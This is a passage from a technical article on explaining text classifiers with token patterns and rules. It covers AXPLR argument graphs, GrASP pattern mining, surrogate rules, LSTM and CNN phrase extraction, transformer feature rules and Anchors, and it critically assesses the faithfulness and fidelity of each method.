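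### Why the prediction stays the same

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni prove that the default argument always ends up with strength $z$ or $-z$, depending on which label it is for. Every other argument passes on all of its strength, so if we count strength for the positive label as plus and strength for the negative label as minus, the total that reaches the default is the sum of the weights and the bias. The process always finishes because no pattern is more specific than itself, so the links cannot form a loop.

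The proof needs the shares to add up to the whole, but they do not have to be equal. In the top-down version, "nothing better" could pass any share of its 0.9 to "better" and the rest to "nothing", and the default would still end at -0.3. If "better" received more than about 78% of the 0.9, however, its strength would fall below 0.5 and "hot sausages" would come first. Preserving the prediction is therefore a useful check on AXPLR's arithmetic, but it does little to justify a particular ranking of the reasons.

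### How many patterns it takes

A program that displays explanations needs a rule for how many patterns to show. The paper calls a set of supporting arguments sufficient if their combined strength, together with the default's base score, outweighs all the attackers. In the bottom-up version of the sausage example, "hot sausages" is sufficient alone, since $-0.1 - 0.1 + 0.5$ is above zero. In the top-down version, "better" leaves the total at $-0.1 - 0.85 + 0.75 = -0.2$, so the explanation needs "hot sausages" as well. The number of patterns needed to explain the same classifier's decision on the same sentence therefore depends on the direction of the links.

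For the clothing reviews, about one to three supporting arguments were enough in 80% of test cases, and for the hotel reviews, three to four were enough. The bottom-up version needed more arguments than the top-down version for the clothing reviews and the SMS messages, probably because the strength was divided among more patterns acting directly on the default.

For SMS messages, the default argument is for "not spam" and has a base score of 5.8, so the classifier gives a message that matches no pattern a spam probability of about 0.3%. When it labelled messages not spam, the default argument alone could outweigh the attacking arguments, but for messages it labelled spam, it took four to six supporting arguments to cover 80% of them.

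This makes it hard to explain either label to users with a single pattern, though for different reasons. A spam label usually results from several patterns adding up, since one pattern would have to contribute more than 5.8 to produce it alone, and the other base scores were much lower than that. The best explanation for "not spam" is often that the message contained too little evidence of spam. No matching phrase can show that, and highlighting a harmless pattern that happened to match would mislead the user.

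The word "sufficient" may also suggest more than the counts show. Each count is the number of supporters needed to outweigh the attackers when all the attackers are still present. It does not show whether a message containing only the displayed phrases would get the same label.

### Plausibility or faithfulness?

One could object that AXPLR makes the explanation more plausible but not more faithful. Unlike the weights, the strengths are not part of the classifier, which doesn't need to divide 0.9 by two to compute the label. The last step of the method exists to make the graph easier for people to read. The main evidence for AXPLR is also about plausibility, since its strengths agreed with people's judgements about clothing reviews better than the flat contributions did.

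Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni concede part of this. They describe AXPLR as "complete but intentionally approximate". It is complete because each matched pattern and the bias has a corresponding argument, and approximate because the strengths rest on the assumption of equal division. They accept the approximation to get plausible explanations. But they also call the underlying graphs faithful to the classifier, citing their proof about the prediction, and argue that the graphs show more accurately than the separate weights how the classifier uses its patterns.

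They think this would matter to someone correcting the classifier. In the spam example, a person who saw -1 next to "free call" might take it for a mistake and change it to 1. A message with both words would then get 7 instead of 5, and the classifier would be overconfident about it. A person who saw that "free call" counts for 5 in total would be less likely to change the weight. The paper does not test whether AXPLR improves such corrections, but the argument seems right to the extent that the weights only make sense together.

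The proof is weaker support, because the top-down and bottom-up versions both preserve the prediction but rank different phrases first. If preserving the prediction were enough to make a ranking of reasons faithful, both rankings would be faithful. So would the flat list, whose entries add up to the same 0.3 once the bias is included.

A better test for this classifier is to change the words and recompute the sum. Replacing "hot sausages" with neutral words lowers $z$ from 0.3 to -0.2 and changes the label to negative. Replacing "better" removes both the 1.2 and the -0.9 terms, which lowers $z$ to 0, and the classifier still labels the sentence positive. Replacing "nothing" raises $z$ to 1.6. On this test, "hot sausages" matters more to the positive label than "better", as in the bottom-up version.

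The example also complicates the objection, because the more faithful explanation here is arguably the less plausible one. "There is nothing better than" is high praise, and most people would say that phrase makes the label positive. The classifier instead counts "nothing better" as slightly negative and gets the label right because the sentence mentions hot sausages. A user who saw "better" at the top of the flat list might well conclude that the classifier had understood the sentence. The bottom-up explanation looks odd because the classifier's behavior is odd, and a person checking the classifier would want to know that.

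However, the bottom-up strengths do not always match the effect of removing a phrase. For another of the paper's hotel reviews, the evidence that the review is fake includes "like I", "my I" and "when I" (the two words in each need only be close together). The word "I" is also a pattern, and AXPLR divides its strength among the more specific patterns it acts on. Part of the strength shown for "my I" therefore comes from "I" alone and would remain if "my" were removed.

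### An exact list and several possible reasons

Even knowing all the weights doesn't settle which pattern is the reason for a label. In the sausage sentence, the matched pattern with the largest weight in favour of the positive label is "a positive word", but the phrase whose removal would change the label is "hot sausages". Both are correct answers to the question of why the classifier chose the label, but they would give a user very different impressions of the classifier.

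The weights can also be partly arbitrary. Suppose "hot sausages" and "sausages of" matched exactly the same training texts. A classifier that gave 0.5 to the first and nothing to the second would make the same predictions on those texts as one that gave 0.25 to each. Details of training, such as the penalty on large weights, determine which classifier we get. The first classifier's explanation would include only "hot sausages", while the second's would give both patterns equal weight. GrASP's correlation check removes the closest duplicates before training, but the weight can still be split in different ways between patterns that overlap less.

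A score shown next to a pattern needs a definition. "This pattern added 1.2" and "the label would change without this phrase" are different claims, and if a display only calls the pattern "the reason", users have to guess which one is meant.

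## Deriving patterns from a classifier that does not use them

Most text classifiers now in use are neural networks, which compute a label from long lists of numbers and never match the text against a pattern. To explain their labels with patterns, we have to derive the patterns from the gold labels of the training texts, the labels that the network predicts, or the numbers that it computes along the way. Patterns from these three sources can look much the same, but they support different claims.

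### Patterns from gold labels

The easiest option is to run GrASP on the gold labels and show the patterns next to the output of any classifier trained on the same texts. These patterns describe the data. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used them this way in two studies of artifacts, which are words or phrases that are irrelevant to a task but frequent in some of its classes.

One study used the inference hypotheses mentioned earlier, from the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI). The pattern for being outside, which had 97% precision, covers both "outside" and "outdoors". Researchers who counted single words had already found these words to be typical of entailed hypotheses. For contradictions, GrASP found a pattern made up of a word for a person, a form of "be", a verb and the preposition "in", as in "girl is swimming in". Verbs with a negative sentiment, such as "attack"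 and "stole", had 75.7% precision for contradiction.

The 97% figure compares entailments only with contradictions, because the researchers left out hypotheses with the third label, "neither". If many of those hypotheses also say that someone is outside, the pattern is a weaker sign of entailment than it looks.

The other study went further, because it trained networks with and without the suspicious texts. The task was to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and other religious topics, in a collection called 20Newsgroups. GrASP returned 133 patterns with a precision of at least 75%. The researchers read them and judged 40 to be irrelevant, including the names "Keith" and "Mozumder", generic words such as "cheers" and "recent", and bits of punctuation. They then removed every training text that matched any of the 40 and trained a convolutional network on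 the rest. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on a sample of the original texts with equally many posts from each class. They tested both on held-out newsgroup posts and on a separate collection of texts about religion:

| Training texts | Accuracy on 20Newsgroups | Accuracy on the separate collection |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 0.810 ± 0.03 | 0.674 ± 0.03 |
| Filtered | 0.800 ± 0.01 | 0.725 ± 0.06 |

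The figures are averages over five runs. The gain of 5.1 points on the separate collection is what we would expect if the network had relied on artifacts that don't carry over. But with standard deviations of 3 and 6 points, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the gain is only about 1.7 standard errors. This is suggestive, but chance could easily produce it.

Even if the gain is real, its cause is unclear. Deleting every post that mentions Keith also deletes whatever else those posts contain, such as a long-running argument or one person's style. A useful control would have been to delete equally many posts that match *relevant* patterns and see whether accuracy still rose. The experiment also compares two networks trained on different texts, so it does not show which of the 40 patterns the first network relied on, or for which posts.

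If a pattern mined from gold labels matches a message, an accurate caption would be "messages like this are usually spam". This caption would be true even if the classifier guessed at random.

### Patterns from predictions

To get patterns that depend on the classifier, we can run it on a collection of texts, then put the texts it labels spam in GrASP's positive set and the others in the negative set. The rest of the mining procedure stays the same. Nobody has to annotate the texts, so they can come from the inbox where the classifier will run.

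Replacing gold labels with predicted ones can change an individual pattern's scores a lot. Pattern A in the earlier example matched 100 of 500 spam messages and 10 of 500 others. Suppose the classifier labels 510 messages spam: 480 of the real spam messages, including all 100 that match A, and 30 of the others, including all 10 that match A. A's precision is 91% for gold spam but 100% for predicted spam, and its information gain rises from 0.07 to 0.12 bits. The ten harmless messages that match A, which were exceptions under the gold labels, now count as evidence for the pattern, although they are the messages whose label a user is most likely to question.

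The texts we use should be ones that the network did not train on. If a network has learned to label all its training texts correctly, its predictions on them are identical to the gold labels, so mining them would return exactly the patterns we already had.

In a related experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues started from about 13,000 English sentences that one system had translated into German, with a quality score for each translation from human judges. The quarter with the best translations became the positive set (easy sentences), and the quarter with the worst became the negative set (hard sentences). Of the 100 patterns that GrASP returned, 60 identified easy sentences with a precision of at least 80%, and each covered between 5% and 35% of them. Many of these patterns match software instructions, such as "select Control > Test Movie". Only 16 patterns identified hard sentences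 with a precision above 60%, compared with 50% for picking sentences at random. One of them is an adjective followed by two nouns, which is ambiguous in phrases such as "new blog entry", where "new" could describe the blog or the entry.

These patterns could help a company decide which sentences to send to a human translator, but they don't imitate the system's output and explain little about how it translates. While reading the patterns, the researchers noticed that the collection consisted of software documentation and reviews. The symbol ">" may have predicted good translations only because the system was better at translating software documentation. The researchers also set aside the middle half of the sentences, so none of these precision figures would hold for a full document.

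### Surrogates and fidelity

An ordered set of rules with a default label assigns a label to every text, which a list of separate patterns alone does not. If we fit such a set to a classifier's predictions, we get a surrogate. Its fidelity is how often it agrees with the classifier, regardless of the gold labels. A surrogate that reproduces all the classifier's predictions, including its mistakes, has a fidelity of 100%, and one that corrects some of those mistakes scores lower.

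High fidelity can be trivial to achieve. If a classifier labels 87% of messages harmless, a surrogate that calls everything harmless has a fidelity of 87%. Some researchers therefore measure how well the rules identify each predicted label. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2018) uses the F-score (the $F_\beta$ given earlier, with $\beta = 1$), with the network's predictions in place of gold labels.

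They explained a small network that sorts newsgroup posts into space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. For every word in a post, they computed the gradient, which measures how slightly increasing the word's weight in the input would change the network's score for its chosen label. They reduced the result to 1 if the word was present and favoured the label, -1 if it was present and counted against it, and 0 if it was absent. They kept the 1,000 most informative words and trained RIPPER, an older rule learner, to predict the network's label from these values.

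The rules had an average precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.69 and an F-score of 0.80. They worked best for space, where a single word such as "orbit" or "moon" was often enough, and worse for electronics and cryptography, which are easier to confuse. The counts published for electronics show how much the choice of measure matters. The rules agreed with the network on 1,398 of 1,579 posts (88.5%), but a rule set that never assigned the electronics label would have agreed on 74%. The rules found only 264 of the 411 posts that the network labelled electronics, which would leave the other 147 without an explanation.

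Some of the rules would make good explanations. The rule "circuit" was correct for all 32 posts it covered. Another rule requires that the post contain "used" and none of eight other words, including "people", "key" and "medication". Sushil and colleagues interpret this as elimination, since the absence of "medication" rules out medicine and the absence of "key" rules out cryptography. This rule may well describe the network fairly, but an explanation based on it could highlight only "used" in the post.

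The 0.80 probably overstates how well the rules match the network's predictions. Sushil and colleagues fitted the rules to those predictions on the test posts and kept the best of many runs, so the score might be lower on new posts. The values 1 and -1 also come from the gradient for the label the network chose, so the inputs to the rules already contain some information about that label.

They also compared their final rules with alternatives whose F-scores were within 1% of the best, because RIPPER's results depend on a random seed and a few settings. For electronics, the alternatives gave the same answer as the final rules on 94% of posts, but on average only 52% of the rules matched exactly. For cryptography, the figures were 97% and 50%. A user could therefore get a different reason for the same label from the same network because someone changed the seed, and fidelity gives no ground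 for preferring one reason to the other.

A pattern from a surrogate can carry the caption "this classifier usually labels messages like this spam", ideally with the percentage and the texts it applies to. This is a claim about the classifier's behaviour, which gold labels cannot support, but it does not explain how the classifier reached the label.

### Phrases from a recurrent network

Looking inside the network might supply what is missing. An early attempt on text came from Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a text one word at a time and updates a memory vector, $c_j$, after the $j$th word. At the end, it computes a score for each label from the final memory. Since the memory starts at zero, the final memory is the sum of all the changes along the way, and the exponential of the score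 for label $i$ splits exactly into one factor per word:

$$\exp(\text{score}_i) = \prod_{j=1}^{T} \beta_{i,j}, \qquad \beta_{i,j} = \exp\big(W_i\,(o_T \odot (\tanh c_j - \tanh c_{j-1}))\big).$$

Here $T$ is the number of words, $W_i$ holds the weights for label $i$, and $o_T$ controls how much each part of the memory counts at the end. A factor above 1 means the memory moved towards the label when the network read the word. An LSTM can erase its memory, so a word with a large factor may have no effect by the end of the text. A second version of the score corrects for this by counting only the part of a word's contribution that is still in memory at the last word.

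To get from words to phrases, Murdoch and Szlam first collected runs of consecutive words that all had factors above 1.1 for some label. For each such phrase, they multiplied the factors of its words, averaged the product over every occurrence in the collection, and divided the average for one label by the average for the other. Phrases with a high ratio include "hidden gem" and "never go back there" for restaurant and business reviews, and "waste of time" for films. To test the phrases, Murdoch and Szlam built a simple classifier that returns the label of the highest-ranked phrase that occurs in the text.

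On Yelp reviews, the LSTM was correct for 95.3% and the phrases for 86.5%. On single sentences from film reviews, the figures were 87.3% and 76.2%. These are accuracies on gold labels, but they limit what the fidelity can be. On Yelp, the two classifiers must disagree on at least 8.8% of reviews, the difference between their accuracies, and at most 18.2%, the sum of their error rates. The fidelity is therefore between about 82% and 91%. For the film sentences, it is between about 64% and 89%.

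The phrase list can fail when a phrase's usual sentiment differs from that of the whole sentence. One film review says "Still, it gets the job done", and then calls the film "a sleepy afternoon rental". The LSTM correctly labels the sentence negative, but the phrase list labels it positive because it contains "gets the job done". The list makes the same mistake with sentences that praise a subject that Hollywood then squandered, or complain about an implausible "happy ending". It also makes the opposite mistake, treating "mess" as negative even when the mess is "big, gorgeous, mind-blowing".

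A phrase's score is an average over many texts, but how the LSTM updates its memory depends on all the preceding text. The phrases are a fair summary of what usually influences this network's decisions, but a given sentence may be an exception. If a phrase indicates a different label from the one the network predicts, a program can detect the mismatch and withhold the explanation. Even when the labels match, the phrase may have had little effect on the network's decision for that sentence.

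### Filters as phrase detectors

Convolutional networks look more promising, because part of their computation closely resembles pattern matching. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) studied networks with 10 or 50 filters, each of which scores every sequence of two, three or four words in a review. The network keeps only each filter's highest score and uses a weighted sum of these scores to get the label. A phrase therefore has no influence on the label unless it gets the highest score from at least one filter.

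Highlighting the top phrase for each filter can give a misleading explanation, because every filter selects a phrase even when none is relevant. In a positive review of a product that "fits perfectly", one filter that counts towards the negative label selected "looking and offers", presumably because the review contained nothing bad.

Jacovi and colleagues removed such accidental picks by giving each filter a threshold and setting every score below it to zero. They defined a threshold's purity as the share of texts scoring at or above it whose predicted label is the one the filter favours, and they chose the lowest threshold with a purity of 75% for each filter. The thresholds removed about 44% of the scores the network had kept, and accuracy on film reviews rose slightly. By this measure, nearly half the phrases that a naive explanation would highlight were noise. For one filter, the threshold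 removed 99.99% of the scores, so the network could do without that filter.

Even after filtering, one filter can match several patterns. A filter has one slot for each word and adds up the words' scores. Since a strong word in one slot can make up for a weak word in another, quite different phrases can pass the threshold. When Jacovi and colleagues grouped the phrases that passed for one filter on Yelp reviews, 83% were variations on a filler word, an intensifier and a positive word, such as "was super intriguing". The other 17% began with "go wrong". This filter counts towards the *positive* label, which makes sense only because "go wrong" nearly always follows "can't" or "won't" on Yelp. An explanation that highlighted "go wrong" as the reason for a positive label would be accurate but look absurd.

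Filters also respond to the absence of certain words. One filter gives "is extremely useful" a score of 9.5 and "is not useful" a score of 2.86, because "not" in the second slot contributes -3.4. A template that lists only the words that raise a filter's score would leave out part of what the filter detects. A hand-made sequence could also fool a filter by pushing its score far beyond the usual range. The highest-scoring phrases that people actually wrote scored about 30% below the best artificially assembled combination of words.

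Still, these phrases have a connection to the label that surrogate rules lack. Both parts of a caption such as "this phrase gave the filter its highest score, and the filter raises the score of the positive label" are facts about the computation that a reader can check. Such captions hold for networks with a single layer of filters, which few people would now choose for a new classifier.

### Neurons and attention in transformers

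Current language models are transformers, which pass a text through many layers and combine information from distant words at each layer. Researchers cannot trace any single component directly to the label, as they can with a filter. Instead, they have tried to describe individual components with token patterns.

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) derived token patterns for the neurons of a six-layer language model. They began with the 20 training texts that activated a neuron most strongly. In each text, they found the token with the highest activation and added context to its left, one token at a time, until the activation reached half its original value. They then replaced each remaining token with padding to see whether the activation depended on it. A second model suggested substitutes for the important tokens, and they kept the substitutes that still produced at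 least half the activation. The results form a graph of alternative token sequences, such as "except" after any of several other words.

Because the graph comes from experiments on the neuron, it separates the words that matter from the ones that happen to be nearby. It can also predict activations. Foote and colleagues built graphs from half the texts and tested their predictions on the other half, where the graphs did better than two simple baselines. The main limitation is that the search starts from 20 strongly activating texts. A neuron can respond to one concept in one collection and to something else in another, and the graph would miss the second.

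Another approach is to derive the rules from the network's weights. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) does this for attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Attention heads are the components that let the model draw on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. The paper describes each head's inputs and outputs in terms of features, which are directions that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out of the model's internal vectors.

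For a given output feature, they computed two kinds of score from the weights. The value score of an input feature measures how much it raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to it. The attention score of a pair measures how strongly a feature of the current token draws attention to a feature of an earlier one. They took the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores and the 100 best partners for each, giving 10,000 pairs. They ranked the pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring each pair's effect on a small set of texts. Each pair with two positive scores is a rule, and the rules predict that the output feature is active if any of these pairs occurs in the text.

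In the first layer, the input features correspond to tokens, so the rules look much like the patterns in this article. One feature is active when "If" occurs earlier in the text and the current token is "then", with any number of tokens in between. Friedman and colleagues found that about 100 such rules describe most features well, although the fit was worse in higher layers.

They also found behaviour that GrASP could not express, because its patterns can only require that tokens be present. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "://" comes before "com", unless the text contains "twitter". The token "twitter" attracts more attention than "://" and lowers the output feature slightly, so the feature stays inactive. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had such a distractor. To test this effect, the researchers added one to four copies of the distractor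 to texts that activated a feature, and the activation fell as they added more copies. Another feature becomes more active the more often the word "games" occurs.

Examples of texts where the feature is active would probably not have revealed the role of "twitter" on their own, because nothing suppressed the feature in those texts. The researchers' evaluation has a similar limitation. They tested the rules on texts with very high activations and on random texts with none, and they point out that such a test rarely includes near misses.

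A hundred rules for one feature of one head is also a lot to read. In their survey of explanation methods, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) place rules among the most abstract kinds of explanation. They note that more abstract explanations are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less. The attention rules gain accuracy but lose most of this ease of understanding. They also explain only when a feature is active. Explaining why a classifier chose a label would also require following the feature through all the later layers.

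### Short rules over internal readings

By contrast, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for very short rules that predict the label directly. Their method, J-Miner, takes a fine-tuned classifier's internal vector at each input token, in a range of layers, and converts each vector into scores for every word in the model's vocabulary. It pools the highest-scoring words into one set per text, leaving out words that name the task or the labels. It then picks the words whose presence in these sets differs most between texts the classifier labels one way and texts it labels the other, and fits a small rule to the classifier's predictions.

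A single word of this kind reproduced an average of 76.7% of the classifiers' decisions across six tasks, compared with the 88.8% reported earlier for 16 words. For SMS spam, one word was enough to reach 90% on the texts used to build the rule.

The researchers also fitted rules in the same way to words that literally occur in the text. On the five tasks where they could compare the two, one internal word had a fidelity of 80.4%, while 32 literal words reached only 74.6%. Highlighting a few keywords is therefore unlikely to explain such classifiers well. The implications for token patterns are less clear, because the literal rules had no word order, hypernyms or parts of speech, and GrASP patterns might have done better.

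The gain in fidelity makes the explanation harder for a user to check against the text. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier labels a text negative, and the internal words include both "worse" and "amazing", neither of which appears in the text. Gao and colleagues caution that the words name internal readings and do not carry their ordinary meanings. A rule that mentions "amazing" may still describe the classifier better than any phrase in the text does.

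## Anchors: word rules found by querying the classifier

The patterns in the last section summarise how a classifier treats many texts, so they can be wrong about any one of them. An anchor is a set of words from a single text. As long as those words are kept, the predicted label usually stays the same when the other words change. To find an anchor, a program makes altered copies of the text, runs the classifier on them and works out which words have to stay. It doesn't need the classifier's weights, so the method works for both a logistic regression and a language model behind a paid interface.

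*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the method. In one of its examples, a recurrent network labels "This movie is not bad" positive, and the anchor is {not, bad}. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) gives a longer example, a restaurant review that calls the food "great", the service "not bad" and the prices "fine". The classifier labels it positive, and the anchor is {great, not, bad, fine}, with a precision of 0.97 and coverage of 0.12.

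### Precision and coverage

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the text and $A$ a set of its words. Let $D(z \mid A)$ be the distribution of altered copies $z$ that still contain all the words in $A$. The precision of $A$ is

$$\text{prec}(A) = P_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\big[f(z) = f(x)\big],$$

and $A$ is an anchor if this is at least a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.95. For the restaurant review, about 97% of the altered copies that kept the four words were still positive. The precision of a GrASP pattern is a share of real texts in a collection, so the two figures aren't comparable even when they happen to be equal.

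The whole text is always an anchor, with a precision of 1, but it explains nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore look for the anchor with the largest coverage among those that reach the threshold. They define coverage as the probability that an altered copy contains the anchor's words when the program holds nothing fixed. Lopardo and colleagues instead define it as the share of texts in a collection that contain the words, so they read 0.12 as 12% of reviews. (That seems high for four words in a collection whose reviews average 11 words.)

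An anchor can show that a classifier ignores most of a text. Ribeiro and colleagues used anchors to explain a system that answers questions about photographs. When asked "What animal is featured in this picture?", the system answered "dog". The anchor was the single word "What", although most people would have assumed that "animal" mattered. The system gave the same answer to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

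### Searching for an anchor

A text with 20 distinct words has more than a million subsets, so the program can't try them all. It starts with the empty set and adds one word per round.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's sentence about "nothing better than hot sausages" shows how this works, because we know exactly how their classifier scores it. Suppose that each word outside the candidate set disappears with probability one half. The precision of each candidate then follows from the weights given earlier:

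| Words held fixed | Precision for the positive label |
|---|---|
| none | 0.438 |
| "nothing" | 0.250 |
| "better" | 0.625 |
| "hot" | 0.625 |
| "sausages" | 0.625 |
| "better", "hot" | 0.750 |
| "hot", "sausages" | 1.000 |

As long as "hot sausages" stays in the text, the score never falls below zero, so {hot, sausages} is the best anchor. This agrees with the earlier test of replacing phrases.

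A greedy search might miss {hot, sausages}. "Better", "hot" and "sausages" tie in the first round, and a search that keeps only "better" would next add "hot", then "sausages", and return all three. "Better" would be in the explanation only because the search happened to start there. A beam search keeps several candidates after each round. With a width of three or more, it would keep all three words after the first round and find {hot, sausages} in the second.

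Ribeiro and colleagues used a beam width of 10. Alibi, Seldon's library of explanation methods, has a default of 1, according to Seldon's code reference *anchor base*, so its search is greedy unless the user changes the setting.

The program has to estimate these precisions by querying the classifier. Giving every candidate the same number of queries would be wasteful. If "bad" has kept the label in 45 of 50 copies and "movie" in 20 of 50, further queries about "movie" are unlikely to put it ahead. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them.

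The search uses an existing algorithm, KL-LUCB, which keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. At each step, it tests one more copy for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and one for whichever other candidate has the highest upper limit. It stops when that upper limit is no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$ above the first candidate's lower limit. With the paper's setting of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the chosen candidate's true precision is, with 95% confidence, at most ten percentage points below that of the best candidate. The algorithm can therefore choose a slightly less precise word, and two runs on the same text can return different anchors.

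The program then checks the winner against the threshold. If the interval includes 0.95, the program keeps sampling until the interval lies entirely above or below that value.

### What replaces the other words

In the 2018 paper, the program replaces each word it changes with a random word of the same part of speech, and is more likely to choose words of similar meaning. "This movie is not bad" might become "This show is not bad". The copies have the same length as the original and mostly read like English.

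The public implementation works differently. By default, the version Lopardo and colleagues examined, available in February 2023, makes $n$ identical copies of the text. For each word outside the candidate anchor, it draws a number from a binomial distribution with parameters $n$ and 1/2, picks that many copies at random and replaces the word in them with the token UNK (for "unknown"). Lopardo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to flipping a fair coin for every such word in every copy. The official release has no similar-word option, but it can use BERT, a language model, to choose replacement words.

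Alibi's *Anchors* documentation describes all three kinds of replacement. Users can also change the probability of replacing a word, which is 0.5 in the documentation's examples.

Copies full of UNKs look nothing like the texts that a classifier is used on. Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* explains the classification of a review that calls a film visually flashy, "narratively opaque" and "emotionally vapid". In one altered copy, only "flashy but narratively", "and" and "in style" are left between the UNKs, and the classifier labels it positive. The label is reasonable for the fragment, but we learn little from it about how the classifier handles reviews that people write. Lopardo and colleagues warn that such unrealistic copies can fool a classifier.

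Replacing words with similar ones has a different drawback. If "excellent" replaces "great" in the restaurant review, the label will probably stay positive, so the search may leave "great" out of the anchor. An anchor found with UNK shows which words have to be present, while one found with similar words shows which words have to stay exactly as they are. Both are useful to know, but a user who sees a highlighted word can't tell which is meant.

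The default implementation also searches for the shortest anchor, whereas the stated objective is to find the one with the largest coverage. If we measure coverage on the UNK copies, the shortest anchor usually has the largest coverage, since a copy keeps $k$ given words with probability $2^{-k}$. The two can differ on real texts. A single rare word, such as "sommelier", is a shorter anchor than {great, food} but occurs in far fewer reviews.

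### How repeating a word can remove it

The UNK scheme has a strange effect on repeated words. Lopardo and colleagues derive this effect for a simple classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good", and negative otherwise.

Take a review that contains "good" once and "very" $m$ times. If we hold only "good" fixed, the label changes only in copies that lose every "very". Each "very" disappears independently with probability 1/2, so all of them disappear with probability $2^{-m}$, and

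$$\text{prec}(\{\text{good}\}) = 1 - 2^{-m}.$$

| Occurrences of "very" | Precision of {good} | Anchor at a threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | {very, good} |
| 3 | 0.875 | {very, good} |
| 4 | 0.9375 | {very, good} |
| 5 | 0.969 | {good} |

Adding one more "very" to the text removes the word from the explanation, although the classifier's decision depends on it as much as before. In 100 runs of the default implementation, Lopardo and colleagues found the same change between four and five occurrences, with some variation between runs.

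The general formula for a classifier that requires a set of words $J$ is

$$\text{prec}(A) = \prod_{j \in J,\; j \notin A} \left(1 - 2^{-m_j}\right),$$

where $m_j$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs. The words that drop out first are the ones the writer repeated most. If "very" and "good" each occur six times, the precision without holding anything fixed is already $(1 - 2^{-6})^2 \approx 0.969$, so even an empty set would pass.

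Other settings move the breakpoint but don't remove it. At a threshold of 0.99, "very" drops out of the anchor at seven occurrences. If the program replaces words with probability 0.8, the precision of {good} is $1 - 0.8^m$, which first passes 0.95 at 14 occurrences.

The effect matters mainly for longer texts. In the restaurant reviews that Lopardo and colleagues used, a word rarely occurs more than three times. Their Yelp reviews are longer, averaging 133 words, and some words occur more than ten times. Many of these are probably words like "the", which seldom decide a label, but a long complaint may well repeat the word that decides its label.

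A user who sees the anchor {good} could reasonably expect this classifier to label "good food" positive. It wouldn't, because "very" is missing. The precision of 0.969 is correct for copies of the original review, nearly all of which still contain a "very".

### Ignored words, linear classifiers and neural networks

Lopardo and colleagues also asked whether anchors pick the right words when we know how the classifier works. Their proofs cover an exhaustive version of the method, which checks every set of words, keeps the shortest ones that reach the threshold, and picks the one with the highest precision. The proofs assume two labels, UNK replacement, and a classifier that takes only TF-IDF values as input. These are word counts, each multiplied by a number $v_j$ that is larger for words that occur in fewer texts. Such a classifier ignores word order, and replacing a word with UNK has the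 same effect as deleting it.

Under these assumptions, a word that the classifier ignores never appears in an anchor, because removing it would shorten the anchor without changing its precision. This doesn't hold for the default implementation, which relies on estimates and an approximate search. In a test on a classifier that gave "indie" a weight of zero, the word still appeared in four of the anchors from 100 runs. A user couldn't tell that it was there by accident.

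If several sets of words are each enough for the label, the exhaustive version returns the shortest. Suppose a classifier assigns the label to any review that contains either "good" or both "not" and "bad", and a review contains all three words. The anchor is {good}, so the user doesn't learn that "not" and "bad" together would also have been enough.

For a linear classifier, let $\lambda_j$ be the weight of word $j$ and $\lambda_0$ the intercept. Let $m_j$ be the number of times the word occurs and $a_j$ the number of those occurrences that the anchor holds fixed. The score of an altered copy is then a sum of many independent coin flips, so it roughly follows a normal distribution, and

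$$\text{prec}(A) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\lambda_0 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j v_j (m_j + a_j)}{\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j^2 v_j^2 (m_j - a_j)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Holding one occurrence of a word fixed raises the average score by $\lambda_j v_j / 2$ and makes the score less variable. The method therefore adds the words with the largest $\lambda_j v_j$ first and stops when the precision is high enough. The approximation requires a text with many distinct words, no weights of zero, and an anchor of at most half the text. The result about the order of the words also requires that the intercept isn't too negative.

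This is reassuring, because words that count against the label never enter the anchor. But words are ranked by what one occurrence adds to the score, regardless of how often they occur. If "tasty" occurs three times and adds 1 each time, while "superb" occurs once and adds 2, "superb" enters the anchor first although "tasty" contributes more in total.

The researchers then compared the default implementation's anchors with this prediction for logistic regressions and for neural networks of 3, 10 and 20 layers. For the networks, they replaced $\lambda_j$ with the gradient of the score with respect to the word's TF-IDF value. They had no proof for this case, but conjectured that a network behaves roughly like a linear classifier near a given text. They measured agreement by the Jaccard index, the number of words two sets share divided by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined.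 Two four-word sets with two words in common score 0.33.

| Classifier and reviews | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Logistic regression, probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 10-layer network, all positive predictions | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10-layer network, probability below 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

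The theory works fairly well for uncertain predictions and poorly for many confident ones. When a classifier is confident, changing the label takes many deletions, so many different sets of words reach 0.95 precision and the program picks among them more or less at random. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) add in a shorter companion paper, *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, that the official implementation isn't designed to return the best anchor. The words highlighted in an obviously positive review are therefore one of many sets that would have worked equally well.

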